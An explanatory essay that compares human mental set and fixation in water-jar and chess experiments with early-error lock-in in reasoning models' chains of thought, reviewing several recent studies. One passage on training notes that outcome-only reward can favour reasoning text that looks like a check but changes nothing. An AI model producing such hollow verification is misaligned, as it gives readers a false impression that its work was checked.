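# Do long reasoning chains entrench errors the way mental set entrenches human fixation?

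## Mental set in people and reasoning chains in models

Mental set, also known by the German word *Einstellung*, is a tendency to approach a problem in a familiar or first-found way that keeps the solver from noticing other ways. It is one kind of fixation, which means being stuck on one idea, use or method while a better one is available. Experiments on it go back to the 1920s and have used arithmetic puzzles, mazes, household objects and chess positions.

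A reasoning model is a language model that its developers train, usually by reinforcement learning (training by reward), to write a long chain of reasoning before its answer. This chain, also called a chain of thought, can run to many thousands of words. In the last few years, people have begun to complain that these models commit early to a flawed approach and spend the rest of the chain elaborating it, much like a person who has found one idea and cannot think of another. To judge the comparison, we need to know fairly exactly how people become fixated and under what conditions the fixation stops.

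### Luchins's water jars

The American psychologist Abraham Luchins published the best-known experiment on mental set in 1942. Shulman (1951), in *On Some Factors Influencing Mechanization in Problem Solving*, traced its method to unpublished work that Zener and Duncker did at the Berlin Institute between 1925 and 1930.

Luchins asked people to picture three unmarked jars, A, B and C, and work out how to measure a given amount of water with them. In one problem, the jars hold 21, 127 and 3 units and the target is 100. The solution is to fill B, then pour from it into A once, which leaves 106, and into C twice, which leaves 100. The same rule, B − A − 2C, solves four more problems, including one with jars of 14, 163 and 25 units and a target of 99, and another with jars of 20, 59 and 4 units and a target of 31. Psychologists call these the set problems because they establish the mental set.

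The series then changes without warning. With jars of 23, 49 and 3, the practised rule (49 − 23 − 3 − 3) gives 20, but so does A − C (23 − 3). With jars of 15, 39 and 3, the rule and A + C both give 18. Luchins called such problems critical. The extinction problem comes after two of these, with jars of 28, 76 and 3 and a target of 25. The practised rule gives 42, and the answer is A − C. Two more critical problems close the series. The complete list, with solutions, appears in *同一問題による同一大学・同一学部学生の15年間の変化* (2006), a Japanese report on fifteen years of students taking a version of the test.

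Most people who had practised the long rule went on using it. Shulman reports that in one group of college freshmen, 77% of the solutions to the first two critical problems used the long rule. Control groups without the practice tended to use the short method. Many of the practised solvers said that the extinction problem had no solution, but Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet note in *The Mechanism of the Einstellung (Set) Effect* that a control group given only this problem solved it quickly. In a later experiment with schoolchildren, Luchins recorded 58% failures on the extinction problem under ordinary conditions. He warned of cases where "instead of the individual mastering the habit, the habit masters the individual", a line reprinted in Psychology Software Tools' notes on the task.

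The critical problems are weaker evidence of fixation than the extinction problem. Shulman noticed that someone who knows the long rule can apply it in a few seconds, and would probably lose time by looking for a shorter one. Sticking with the rule there is not obviously a mistake. In the extinction problem, the rule gives the wrong amount, and the person still fails to find a subtraction that an unpractised person finds at once.

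Luchins stated that practice on set problems beyond the first made no difference, but he never published systematic evidence for this. Crooks and McNeil (2009) tested the claim in *Increased Practice with “Set” Problems Hinders Performance on the Water Jar Task*. They randomly assigned 81 undergraduates to solve 0, 1, 5, 10, 20 or 40 set problems, then gave everyone the same two critical problems, the extinction problem and two more critical problems.

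| Set problems solved first | None | 1 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short way on both critical problems | 76% | 22% | 27% | 0% | 12% | 7% |
| Solved the extinction problem | 95% | 89% | 100% | 100% | 75% | 43% |
| Short way on both later critical problems | 95% | 89% | 73% | 60% | 38% | 29% |

Crooks and McNeil conclude that Luchins was wrong, and overall flexibility did fall steadily with practice. But a single set problem was enough to cut the share choosing the short way from 76% to 22%, which is not far from what Luchins said. Students took much longer to become blind to the only available solution. They all still solved the extinction problem after ten set problems, but fewer than half did after forty. The groups averaged only about 13 people, and the trend for the extinction problem only just reached statistical significance (p = .048), so the exact shape of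 that curve is not very reliable.

The extinction problem also weakened the set. Of the 81 students, 24 used the short way on both critical problems before it, and 44 did afterwards. More time also helps. Shulman describes a 1950 experiment in which the psychologist Milton Rokeach varied how long people had between seeing a water-jar problem and writing down a solution. The groups with the least time gave the most rigid solutions, and Luchins also found that time pressure made people keep using the long rule. So this human evidence doesn't support the view that more thinking makes a person more fixated.

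### A familiar checkmate hides a shorter one

In the water-jar experiments, the experimenter creates the habit a few minutes before testing it. Bilalić and colleagues wanted to know whether the effect also holds for experts solving hard problems with knowledge acquired over years. They used chess, partly because ratings measure players' strength on a common scale.

The team showed strong chess players a position with two forced wins and asked for the shortest. One was the smothered mate, a five-move sequence all good players know, in which the attacker gives up the queen to lure an enemy piece onto the square the king needs for its escape. The other was less familiar and took three moves. The players thought aloud, and all of them found the smothered mate quickly and then said they were looking for something shorter. The team then showed those who missed the three-move win almost the same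 position, with one piece moved so that only the three-move win worked. The team also gave this second position to weaker players, who had not seen the first.

| Players (standard deviations above the average player) | Found the short mate with the familiar mate present | Found the short mate with the familiar mate absent |
|---|---|---|
| International Masters (+5) | 50% | 100% |
| Masters (+4) | 18% | 100% |
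| Candidate Masters (+3) | 0% | 100% |
| Class A (+2) | not tested | 63% |
| Class B (+1) | not tested | 13% |
| Class C (average) | not tested | 0% |

Comparing the two columns shows that players distracted by the familiar mate did about as well as undistracted players rated three standard deviations, or 600 points, lower. International Masters (50%) did about as well as Class A players (63%), Masters (18%) as Class B players (13%), and Candidate Masters as Class C players (both zero). A player has almost no chance of losing a game to someone that much weaker. The Candidate Master comparison tells us less than the others, because two groups that both score zero could still differ a good deal in ability. The figures also come from a single pair of positions, though Bilalić and colleagues report similar gaps with other positions and with the more natural instruction to find the best move.

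The column of 100% scores shows that the players had all the knowledge they needed for the short mate, but the presence of a good idea kept them from using it. Removing that idea did not fully restore their performance. Players who had first struggled with the two-mate position took 78 seconds on average to find the short mate once the other mate was removed, even though they had already studied nearly the same board. Players of comparable strength who came to it fresh took 37 seconds.

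To find out why players missed the short mate, the researchers recorded the eye movements of two new groups of Candidate Masters. Again, nobody found the short mate when the familiar smothered mate was present, and everybody found it when the smothered mate was absent. The players in the first group all said they had looked for a shorter win, but they kept looking back at the squares and pieces of the smothered mate throughout and spent little time on the squares that the shorter win needed. Players in the second group at first divided their gaze evenly between relevant and irrelevant squares, then settled on the relevant ones shortly before announcing the answer.

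*Why Your First Idea Can Blind You to a Better One*, by Bilalić and McLeod in Scientific American, describes how chess players reacted when they learned that the quick mate had been there from the start. One insisted, "It is a different problem; it must be." Something similar seems to happen with water-jar problems. *Using position rather than color at the traffic light* describes think-aloud records in which people search for another method but still begin with the wrong element, influenced by the solution they already know.

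Bilalić and colleagues explain mental set as a loop. Recognising a situation as familiar activates a schema, a package of knowledge about how to deal with situations of that kind. The schema directs attention to the features that fit it. The person then notices mainly those features, which seems to confirm the schema, and gives alternatives less consideration, without being aware of any of this. They also propose that the same loop lies behind confirmation bias, missed diagnoses and many other errors, but that is a hypothesis, and they list testing it as future work. The narrower finding is solid, and it implies that a solver's sincere statement that they are searching for alternatives is poor evidence that they are doing so.

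### When the familiar idea is a blunder

In the chess position just described, the familiar idea wins but takes more moves than necessary. Sheridan and Reingold (2013), in *The Mechanisms and Boundary Conditions of the Einstellung Effect in Chess*, studied what happens when the familiar idea is bad. They recorded the eye movements of 17 experts and 17 novices, who had up to three minutes to choose White's best move in each position. Four of the positions resembled a well-known checkmate in one corner of the board, but a defending piece made the mate impossible. The best move was always elsewhere on the board, so the recordings could distinguish attention to the familiar idea from attention to the best move.

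In one position the familiar move was still good for White, though not the best. Eight of the 17 experts and eight of the 17 novices chose it. In the other three positions the familiar move was a blunder that lost material or badly weakened White. No expert chose it, and most novices avoided it too.

The players' eye movements matched their choices. Those who settled on the good-but-inferior move, experts and novices alike, looked at its corner at much the same rate throughout. The nine experts who found the best move looked at that corner less as time went on. When the familiar move was a blunder, both experts and novices looked at the corner less over time. Nearly all players started by looking at that corner (experts' eyes reached it in an average of 0.4 seconds), so they differed in whether they later looked elsewhere.

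Sheridan and Reingold suggest feedback as the explanation. A player who follows a blunder a move or two ahead sees that it is a mistake and has a reason to search again, whereas an advantageous move gives no such signal. Interviews after the test showed that, of the sixteen players who picked the good-but-inferior move, two experts and four novices had not ruled out that it was checkmate. These six had made an error that their choices alone would not reveal, and because the move looked fine anyway, nothing prompted them to discover it.

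Only one position tested a familiar move that was good but inferior, and that position also differed from the other three in other ways, so the boundary needs replication before anyone relies on it heavily. It must also be consistent with Luchins's extinction problem, where people remain stuck even though the practised rule clearly fails. I think the two results are compatible, because abandoning an idea and finding a better one are separate steps.

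Seeing a rule fail gives a reason to abandon it but doesn't reveal an alternative. After forty repetitions of the same rule, an alternative may be hard to find.

Neither chess study settles whether the narrowed gaze or the failure to find anything better comes first. To test this, Ninomiya, Terai and Miwa (2022) returned to water jars in *Differences in the distribution of attention to trained procedure*. Each problem used five jars in a row. In one example, the jars hold 65, 63, 79, 24 and 41 units and the target is 14. The practised method subtracts the two right-hand jars from the middle one (79 − 24 − 41), and the shorter method subtracts only the left-most jar from the middle one (79 − 65). After the practice problems, students were given 50 problems that either method would solve. Of the 46 students in the analysis, 31 discovered the shorter method at some point and 15 never did.

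Future finders and non-finders looked at the jars in practically the same way on the first of the five practice problems, but a difference appeared later, while both groups were still using the long method. On the problem just before their discovery, finders spent about 12% of their looking time on the left-hand jars, against 3% for non-finders at a comparable stage. Non-finders' bias had grown with repetition, while finders' had not. This evidence is only suggestive, because the team looked for the growth after seeing the main results and estimated the non-finders' figures from a straight line fitted to each person's data. Still, it agrees with Crooks and McNeil in suggesting that some people become more fixed on a method as it keeps working, and that those who escape were already glancing elsewhere before they had any reason to.

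Functional fixedness is closely related to mental set but concerns the uses of objects. *Problem Solving* (Öllinger and Goel, 2010) describes the standard example, Duncker's candle problem, in which people receive a candle, matches and a box of thumbtacks and have to mount the candle on a wall. The solution is to empty the box, tack it to the wall and stand the candle on it. Few people think of this when the tacks are in the box, because a full box looks like just a container. More do when the tacks lie beside it. The effect may have a limited range. Munoz-Rubke (2018) found that misleading knowledge about an object's function blocked people in simple mechanical puzzles but played no role in harder ones.

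### How a reasoning model writes its chain

A language model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. The network takes in the problem and everything written so far, and computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software picks one token, appends it, and runs the network again on the text that is now one token longer. The part already written is the prefix. If $x$ is the problem and $y_1, \dots, y_T$ are the tokens of the chain, the probability of the whole chain is

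$$P(y_1, \dots, y_T \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} P(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}).$$

Every factor in that product depends on the whole prefix, so a wrong step at token 200 is still part of the input when the model produces token 20,000. The model can write that the step was wrong and write a different one, but in ordinary generation it cannot erase anything, so the mistake and its retraction both stay in the prefix.

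The software usually picks each token at random according to the computed probabilities. This is called sampling, and a setting called temperature controls how often unlikely tokens come up. Two runs on the same problem can therefore diverge at an early token and end in different answers. A restart means discarding all or part of the reasoning chain and generating again from what remains. A full restart keeps only the problem, while a partial restart cuts the chain back to an earlier point, such as the line before a suspect step, and samples a new continuation from there.

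The probabilities come from training. Developers first adjust the network's weights so that it predicts the next token in a very large body of text. Usually they then train it on examples of good answers. For reasoning models, they add reinforcement learning on problems with checkable solutions. The model generates many chains for a problem, a program checks the final answers, and an update makes the chains that reached a correct answer more probable and the others less probable.

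In its simplest form, this reward depends only on the final answer. A chain that makes a mistake and corrects it gets the same reward as one that was right throughout, while a chain that builds on its mistake to the end gets none. Such training can therefore favour reflection, meaning text in which a model re-examines a step or answer it has already produced, when reflection tends to lead to correct answers. It can also favour text that looks like a check but changes nothing, as long as the chains containing it mostly end in correct answers.

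Most written text agrees with what precedes it, so training a model to predict the next token favours continuing an argument over overturning it. But rewarding correct answers favours overturning a bad argument when the model is able to. We can't tell from the mechanism alone which pressure is stronger in a chain of 20,000 tokens.

### Two sources of set

The human experiments mix two things that are easier to separate in a model. In Luchins's experiment, the mental set comes from earlier practice. A person solves five problems by one rule and carries the rule into the sixth. The nearest counterpart in a model is training, which makes some approaches far more probable than others before the model has seen the problem. Worked examples in a prompt are another, very literal counterpart. An experimenter could put Luchins's five solved problems into the prompt and follow them with jars of 28,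 76 and 3.

In the chess experiments, the obstacle is the player's first idea within the problem, because seeing the smothered mate interferes with all later thinking. The counterpart in a model is the prefix, where an approach the model has already written becomes input for whatever it writes next. In people, the effect of the first idea can't be perfectly separated from the effect of past experience, because the smothered mate comes to mind first only for someone who has played chess for years. But Bilalić and colleagues held that experience roughly constant and varied whether the board offered the familiar mate, so their result concerns the presence of the idea.

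Restarting the chain can show whether a set comes from the prefix or from training, because it removes the prefix and leaves the training unchanged. Suppose a model begins a geometry problem with the wrong theorem and reaches a wrong answer. If fresh chains nearly always begin with that theorem too, the set lies in the weights or the prompt, and discarding the prefix will help little. If most fresh chains take another route and succeed, the model was already able to solve the problem and the prefix kept it from doing so. Similarly, the chess masters found the short mate as soon as the familiar one was gone.

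Nobody can run this test properly on people. A person who starts again remembers the first attempt, as the chess players' 78 seconds show, so researchers have to compare different people or slightly different problems. A person's first idea can also fade during a break, which is one explanation for the benefits of incubation (setting a problem aside for a while), whereas a model's prefix stays unchanged. Language models contain a component called attention, which weights earlier tokens when computing the next one, but sharing a name with what the eye trackers measured in chess players is not evidence of a shared mechanism.

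### Three claims in one question

The question of whether long reasoning chains entrench errors the way mental set entrenches human fixation combines three claims, each of which could be true even if the next is false.

Lock-in occurs when an early wrong step persists through the rest of a chain. Hard problems produce both early mistakes and wrong answers, so finding the two together does not show that the mistakes caused the wrong answers. A better test compares chains that continue from the wrong step with chains that restart just before it. If 80 of 100 continuations and 75 of 100 restarts end in a wrong answer, the step made little difference. If only 20 of the restarts do, the step made a wrong answer much more likely.

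Entrenchment is the stronger claim that the more a model writes after a wrong step, the less likely it is to abandon that step. Let $h(n)$ be the chance that a chain abandons the wrong step in its next 1,000 tokens, given that it has kept to it for $n$ tokens so far. Under lock-in alone, $h(n)$ is low. Under entrenchment, the added text makes $h(n)$ fall as $n$ grows. The average rate across many problems can also fall when no chain has become harder to leave. If half of all wrong steps are easy to spot, with a constant 20% chance of abandonment in every 1,000 tokens, and half are hard to spot, with a constant 2% chance, the average rate starts at 11% and drops to about 4% after 10,000 tokens, because most of the easy cases have gone by then. A fair test holds the problem and the wrong step fixed and varies only how much elaboration follows.

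The human evidence for entrenchment is weaker than the comparison suggests. Crooks and McNeil, and Ninomiya and colleagues, measured mental set growing over dozens of separate problems that the old method kept solving. Within a single chess problem, Sheridan and Reingold's players who stuck with the familiar move showed a steady bias in their gaze, with no significant trend. That is the pattern of lock-in, although with eight players in each group the study could have missed a modest trend.

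Comparing a model's persistent errors to human fixation is a claim about their causes and conditions. A stuck chess master has the knowledge to do better but loses access to it because a plausible idea is present. The master keeps looking at that idea while reporting a search for others, and drops it when it turns out to be a blunder. Researchers can test for each of these features in a model. Fresh chains should succeed where the stuck chain fails, and text announcing a new approach should keep reusing parts of the old one. The model should also abandon a wrong step more easily when it soon produces an absurdity, such as a negative length or a program that crashes, than when it leads to a believable number. A model that never had the relevant ability would also repeat its error to the end of the chain, but it would be more like a Class C player who can't find the three-move mate than a master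 who misses it because of a better-known one.

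## The case that long chains lock in early errors

Each new token depends on all the tokens before it, including any mistakes. The argument for lock-in is that a model that starts badly will therefore usually continue badly, and that a higher token limit will mostly lead it to elaborate on the same mistake. Experiments from 2025 and 2026 support parts of this argument, mostly with small models and mostly in mathematics.

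### How a wrong premise gathers support

Here is an invented example. A trader sells two watches for £120 each, making a 20% profit on one and a 20% loss on the other. Did the trader gain or lose overall? A chain might run like this:

> One watch gains 20% and the other loses 20%. They sold for the same price, so the gain and the loss are equal. 20% of £120 is £24, so the trader gains £24 on one and loses £24 on the other. Wait, let me check that. £24 − £24 = £0. Yes, the trader breaks even.

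In fact the trader loses £10. The first watch cost £100 and the second £150, so the trader paid £250 and received £240. The mistake is in the second sentence, which calculates both percentages from the selling price instead of the cost. Everything after it follows correctly. The check doesn't reveal the mistake because it uses the same £24, and breaking even is a believable result, so there is no obvious reason to look again.

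An idealised calculation shows how such a mistake could become harder to leave. Treat the model's predictions as a mixture of two kinds of solution, a wrong one ($W$) that works from the selling price and a right one ($R$) that works from the cost. If $p$ is the prefix and the model adds a sentence $s$, Bayes' rule gives the new odds between them:

$$\frac{P(W \mid p, s)}{P(R \mid p, s)} = \frac{P(W \mid p)}{P(R \mid p)} \times \frac{P(s \mid W, p)}{P(s \mid R, p)}$$

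Suppose the solution starts with a 60% chance of being the wrong kind, or odds of 1.5 to 1. If the first sentence is five times as likely to appear in a wrong solution as in a right one, the odds rise to 7.5 to 1, or 88%. A second sentence like it raises them to 37.5 to 1, or 97%. Neither sentence adds any information about the watches, but both count as evidence about which kind of solution this is, just as they would if someone else, not the model, had written them.

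This is the best theoretical argument for entrenchment as well as lock-in, because the odds of the wrong approach grow with every sentence that fits it. But a real network doesn't have to behave like this mixture. Reinforcement learning could make "Wait, 20% of what?" a likely continuation after this kind of sentence, and once that question is in the prefix, it lowers those odds by the same rule. Only experiments can measure how strongly the prefix favors continuing with the same approach.

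### Continuing from failed attempts

In *ParaThinker*, Wen, Su and colleagues (2025) call this pull "Tunnel Vision" and test for it directly. They used DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small model with 1.5 billion parameters that DeepSeek made by training an existing model on reasoning chains from its much larger model, R1. The problems came from the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a hard contest for secondary-school students.

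Wen and colleagues had the model attempt each problem several times, kept the attempts that ended in a wrong answer, and cut them off after 100, 200, 400, 800 or 1,600 tokens. They then had the model continue from each cut 16 times and averaged the accuracy, using a prefix of zero tokens as the fresh start. Accuracy fell as the flawed prefix got longer. They conclude that a longer prefix makes it harder for the model to switch to a correct solution, even with plenty of tokens left.

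Accuracy would fall in this test for any solver, so the fall is not by itself evidence of entrenchment. The same thing happens in a game that a player wins by getting at least six heads in ten coin tosses. If we take only the losing games, keep the first few tosses of each and replay the rest, the player wins fewer replays the more tosses we keep. Each toss is independent, but losing games have more tails than average, and keeping more of their tosses keeps more of those tails.

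The same holds for chains. For a given problem, let $v$ be the chance of a right answer from a fresh start, and let $V_n$ be the chance once the model has written a particular first $n$ tokens. Continuations from failed attempts then have an average accuracy of

$$E[V_n \mid \text{failed}] = \frac{v - E[V_n^2]}{1 - v}.$$

With no prefix, the accuracy equals $v$. As the prefix grows, some chains become more likely to succeed and others less likely, which spreads the values of $V_n$ towards 0 and 1. The average of $V_n^2$ can therefore never fall, so the accuracy can never rise, and it reaches zero when the prefix is the whole failed attempt. Apart from sampling noise, the direction of the curve was certain in advance, provided the continuations used the same settings as the original attempts.

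The experiment can still show how early accuracy falls. A prefix of 1,600 tokens is a twentieth of the 32,000 that the team allowed per chain in a related test, so a clear fall by that point means the opening has considerable influence. But a longer prefix may lower accuracy by making the model more likely to stick with a mistake it has already made, or it may just be more likely to contain the mistake, since the first 100 tokens of a chain often do little more than restate the problem. Prefixes from successful attempts wouldn't show which explanation is right, because the same arithmetic guarantees that accuracy doesn't fall as those prefixes get longer. Only the fixed-step test of entrenchment described earlier would separate the two explanations.

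Wen and colleagues also found that the small model's accuracy with a single chain soon stopped improving as they allowed it more tokens. When they divided the same number of tokens among several independent chains and took the most common answer, accuracy was higher, and with 64 full-length chains it was much higher. They infer that the model had the ability but used its tokens badly, so they built a method that reasons along parallel paths. The comparison resembles the one with the chess masters, but it's weaker evidence of fixation because voting also cancels out random slips, so it would help even a solver that never gets stuck.

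### After a wrong first step

*Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning* (Liao, Chen and colleagues, June 2025) examined the opening of reasoning chains from two somewhat larger models, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B and Qwen3-8B. Each model wrote 64 chains for each of 60 AIME questions. The team counted everything before the first "Alternatively" as the first step, since that word often marks a change of approach. They cut each chain there, made the model answer at once, and called the first step wrong if that answer was wrong.

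The team set aside questions that a model always or never solved. With the 7B model, chains with a wrong first step reached the right answer about 40 percentage points less often than the others. The gap was 43 points among the hardest questions and 33 among the easiest, so differences in difficulty can't explain most of it. Qwen3-8B showed a similar pattern.

However, a first step can be labeled "wrong" without containing a mistake, because a sound but half-finished argument also yields a wrong answer when the model has to answer immediately. A first step labeled "right" often contains most of the solution, and the model only has to avoid abandoning it. The 40-point gap therefore combines the harm done by a mistake with the advantage of having nearly finished.

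Liao and colleagues then altered the first step themselves. They took the final write-up from a chain that had reached the right answer, removed the sentences that announced the answer, and presented the rest to the model as its own first step. In a second version, they also changed the answer by 1 or 10 wherever it still appeared. One example correctly derives m = 100 and n = 13 but gives m + n as 103 instead of 113. Both versions ended with "Alternatively", and the model continued from there.

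| Model | Final accuracy after the correct version | Final accuracy after the altered version | Average tokens written after the altered version |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 94.8% | 28.5% | 1,120 |
| Qwen3-8B | 71.4% | 37.0% | 8,087 |

These drops are large, especially since a single addition would expose the mistake in that example. But the altered step was a nearly complete solution with a sound approach and one wrong number. A model that goes on to answer 103 has accepted a stated result without recomputing it. This is a serious weakness, but it differs from mental set, which involves attachment to a bad approach. The results in the table don't support entrenchment either. Qwen3-8B wrote about seven times as much after the altered step as the other model and recovered more often, though it also abandoned correct results more often. Two models are too few to establish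 a trend.

The study's most useful comparison uses LaBoR, a benchmark the team built from 53 competition questions. Each question comes with a flawed first step that the 7B model wrote, averaging 1,355 tokens. The team kept only steps from which both that model and a related 14B model had failed to recover. Eight open models (models whose weights anyone can download) then answered each question both from scratch and by continuing from the flawed step.

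Seven of the eight models did worse with the flawed step, typically by 3.7 to 11.4 points, while Qwen3-235B-A22B lost nothing. These losses are much smaller than 40 points, and they better measure the effect of a bad start because each model's fresh attempts at the same questions provide the baseline. The questions were hard, with a best score of 47.2%, so accuracy had less room to fall. The sample was also only 53 questions, so a loss of 3.7 points is about two questions.

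Further training didn't remove the problem. Two of the eight models, Skywork-OR1-32B and Light-R1-32B-DS, are further-trained versions of a third, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B. Both scored considerably higher than the original from scratch, but the flawed step lowered their scores by 9.4 and 9.5 points, compared with 3.7 for the original. One possible reason is that a model that solves more questions from scratch has more correct answers that the flawed step could turn wrong. The difference between their drops and the original's is only about three questions.

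### Going back to the same idea

For larger models, much of the evidence comes from reading the chains. Marjanović, Patel and colleagues (2025) did this for the full 671-billion-parameter R1 in *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* and found that it usually restates the problem, works through it once to a provisional answer, and then reconsiders that answer repeatedly before finishing. Early reconsiderations often try a new way of setting up the problem, while later ones mostly go back over formulations the model has already examined, which the team calls rumination.

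In one of their examples, eight people sit at a round table and three of them want to sit together. R1 first treats the three as a block and gets 5! × 3! = 720 seatings, which is correct. It then fixes one person's seat and gets 240. In its thirteenth cycle, it fixes a seat again, gets 240 again and writes a question about which number is correct. By the twentieth cycle, it has reached 480. R1 keeps returning to an unhelpful formulation, much as the chess players' eyes kept returning to the smothered mate. But its first approach was correct, so this example doesn't show it getting stuck on the first approach it tried.

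Marjanović and colleagues measured rumination by counting how often a chain repeats the same five-word sequences. Repetition increased with the difficulty of the mathematics problem, and they found some evidence that it was higher in chains that ended in a wrong answer. Length may explain some of this, because harder problems lead to longer chains, and longer texts repeat themselves more even when nothing has gone wrong. Across four types of task, though, repetition did not simply follow chain length.

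Marjanović and colleagues also sampled 50 chains for each AIME 2024 problem and sorted them by length. On many problems, accuracy rose with length up to a point and then fell. They suggest two causes. In some chains, R1 starts down a wrong path and keeps trying until it gives up, which is lock-in. In others, it finds the right solution, wrongly rejects it on checking and ends up with a different answer, which is closer to the opposite of lock-in. The researchers say the result is not evidence against giving models more tokens, since some problems need a long chain. It is also unclear whether longer chains cause the errors, because a chain that is going badly tends to run longer.

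Rumination may also depend on how developers train a model. In a later comparison, Marjanović and colleagues found that Qwen3's reasoning closely resembles R1's, while OpenAI's gpt-oss follows a very different pattern. Accuracy still seemed to peak at an intermediate chain length in all three models.

*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), a study from Apple, tested reasoning models on puzzles of adjustable size. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the solver moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The team extracted the candidate solutions from the chains of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from early 2025, and checked each with a simulator. On small puzzles, right solutions tended to appear early. On medium ones, the model usually tried wrong solutions first and found right ones later,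 which counts against any general claim of lock-in. Past a certain size, no right solution appeared, and the paper reports that the model often "fixates" on an early wrong one and wastes its remaining tokens.

Critics disputed the collapse on large puzzles. One objection is that a river-crossing puzzle, in which pairs of people share a boat, has no solution for six or more pairs when the boat holds three, the capacity the study used for its larger versions. Another is that writing out long solutions uses much of the token limit. A Tower of Hanoi with $n$ disks needs at least $2^n - 1$ moves, so twelve disks need 4,095. At about ten tokens a move, writing the solution once would take about 41,000 of the 64,000 tokens allowed. The token limit can't explain the failures at eight disks, which need only 255 moves, but occasional mistakes might. A solver that gets each move right 99% of the time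 would get all 255 right only about 8% of the time.

Shojaee and colleagues kept the remark about fixation in the version they published at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, later in 2025, but their evidence for it is thin. They recorded where each candidate solution appeared in the chain, whether it was right, and at which move it failed. To show fixation, they would also need to show that later attempts resemble the early ones more than fresh attempts do. The models they tested also wrote less as puzzles approached the size at which accuracy collapsed, which doesn't fit well with the idea that models elaborate endlessly.

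### When the wrong answer takes the lead

*The Image Still Has a Say* (Pan, Xu and Shen, October 2026) tracked a model's preference between answers as its reasoning chain grew. The model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, answers questions about pictures. It writes out its steps when prompted but wasn't trained to reason at length, so the results may not carry over to models that were. The team took multiple-choice questions that the model got wrong, kept the picture and question fixed, and measured the probability of each option after 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of the chain.

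Before any reasoning, the right option averaged 0.285, slightly ahead of the option the model eventually chose, at 0.268. A quarter of the way through, the wrong option led by 0.285 to 0.266, and it stayed ahead to the end. Because the team had selected wrong answers, the wrong option was bound to overtake at some point, so the finding of interest is how early it did.

The errors vary widely around that average. Early commitment describes 33.8% of them, in which the wrong option had taken the lead by the midpoint of the chain and never lost it. In the other two-thirds, the leading option still changed in the second half.

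The picture still supported the right answer more than the wrong one. Pan and colleagues replaced it with a blank, blurred or unrelated image and measured how much each option's probability fell. By the end of the chain, the real picture added 0.074 to the right option's probability and only 0.015 to the wrong one's, but the wrong option was still more probable. Pan and colleagues describe these measurements as correlational.

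They also tested whether shifting some of the network's attention from the text about the chosen answer to relevant parts of the picture would help as it produced its final answer, with the chain left unchanged. Accuracy rose by 2.6 points on average across six models and five benchmarks, whereas having the model answer again from the same chain added 0.4 points in a smaller comparison. With Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the correction rate was between 7% and 18% depending on the benchmark, and the spoiling rate between 1% and 3%, so most of the wrong answers stayed wrong. But in some cases the model still had access to the information it needed, and the text it had written was keeping it from using that information. This is the closest parallel here to what happened to the chess masters.

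### Familiar puzzles with trivial answers

The obstacles described so far come from text the model has just written, but training can also create a set. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) found what looks very much like Luchins's effect in models that were among the strongest available in July 2025. They wrote trivial questions that resemble famous puzzles. One states that in a room of n people there is a 50.7% chance that at least two share a birthday, and then asks how many rooms there are (the answer is one).

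The models often missed it. Their chains typically began by noting that the question resembled the birthday paradox, then applied the elaborate solution the real paradox requires. When the team asked for longer reasoning, accuracy fell for Claude Opus 4 and DeepSeek-R1. The researchers set the amount of reasoning here, so hard questions producing long chains can't explain the drop.

They then added distracting mathematical statements to the questions. In another set of trivial questions without the famous framing, more distractors had generally made the models less accurate. With the famous framing, more distractors tended to make the models more accurate when the researchers set the reasoning budget, most clearly for OpenAI's o3. Gema and colleagues explain that the extra material made the famous puzzle harder to recognise, so the models dealt with the question actually asked. Bilalić and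 colleagues did much the same when they moved one chess piece so that the familiar mate no longer worked. The explanation is less certain for o3, because OpenAI doesn't reveal its full chains and Gema's team had to infer the cause from accuracy alone.

The models showed a similar habit on questions without the famous framing. One might mention an apple and an orange, add some irrelevant probabilities and ask how many fruits there are. With almost no reasoning, the models nearly always answered two. As Claude Opus 4 reasoned for longer, its accuracy dropped from nearly 100% to between 85% and 90%. In the chains that went wrong, a model would get distracted, consider the simple answer and then go back to the distractors, so the difficulty was in staying with the right answer after thinking of it.

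These effects don't extend to reasoning in general. Gema and colleagues designed the questions to make long reasoning fail, and on standard arithmetic tests the same kind of models stayed accurate as their chains grew. The trends also differed from model to model. On logic puzzles, the longest chains failed differently, by testing too many possibilities and doubting sound deductions.

### How training can narrow the options

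If training makes one approach far more probable than the rest, a model will have fewer alternatives to turn to when that approach fails. *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?* (Nguyen, Shojaee and colleagues, May 2026), a study of models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, shows how this can happen. It measures pass@1, the chance that a single attempt is right, and pass@k, the chance that at least one of k independent attempts is right. Training models to reason usually raises pass@1 but can lower pass@k for large k, so the model no longer solves some problems, even in many attempts, that it used to solve occasionally.

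Nguyen and colleagues trace this to what they call forks in the road, which are points in a training example where several continuations look reasonable and the text gives no reason for the one the solution took. To isolate these forks, they built an artificial task in which a starting value leads into two branches of calculations, and only one branch reaches the quantity in the question. The model could identify that branch by tracing back from the quantity, but the training solutions start down it without explanation.

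As training on these solutions continued, pass@1 kept rising, while pass@k for large k rose and then fell. The model also became very confident in its choice at the fork, whether or not the choice was right. Reordering the equations in the question, which changes nothing mathematically, could make it pick a different branch.

The loss disappeared when models were trained on solutions that worked backwards from the target, which left no branch to choose, and pass@k stayed high. Pass@k also stayed high when the solutions ran forwards but opened with a sentence explaining why this branch was the right one. In that version, the 0.5-billion-parameter model still solved practically every problem at least once in 32 attempts after 16 passes through the training data. In a reinforcement-learning experiment, coverage also shrank only when the solutions contained forks.

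Another experiment comes even closer to Luchins's design, in which people learned from every set problem to expect only one route to the answer. The team trained models on school-level word problems, with half the solutions in ordinary language and half in computer code. As training went on, pass@k for large k fell sharply when each problem came with only one kind of solution, but only slightly when each came with both. The overall mix was the same, so the models seem to have needed to see more than one route to the answer for a single problem.

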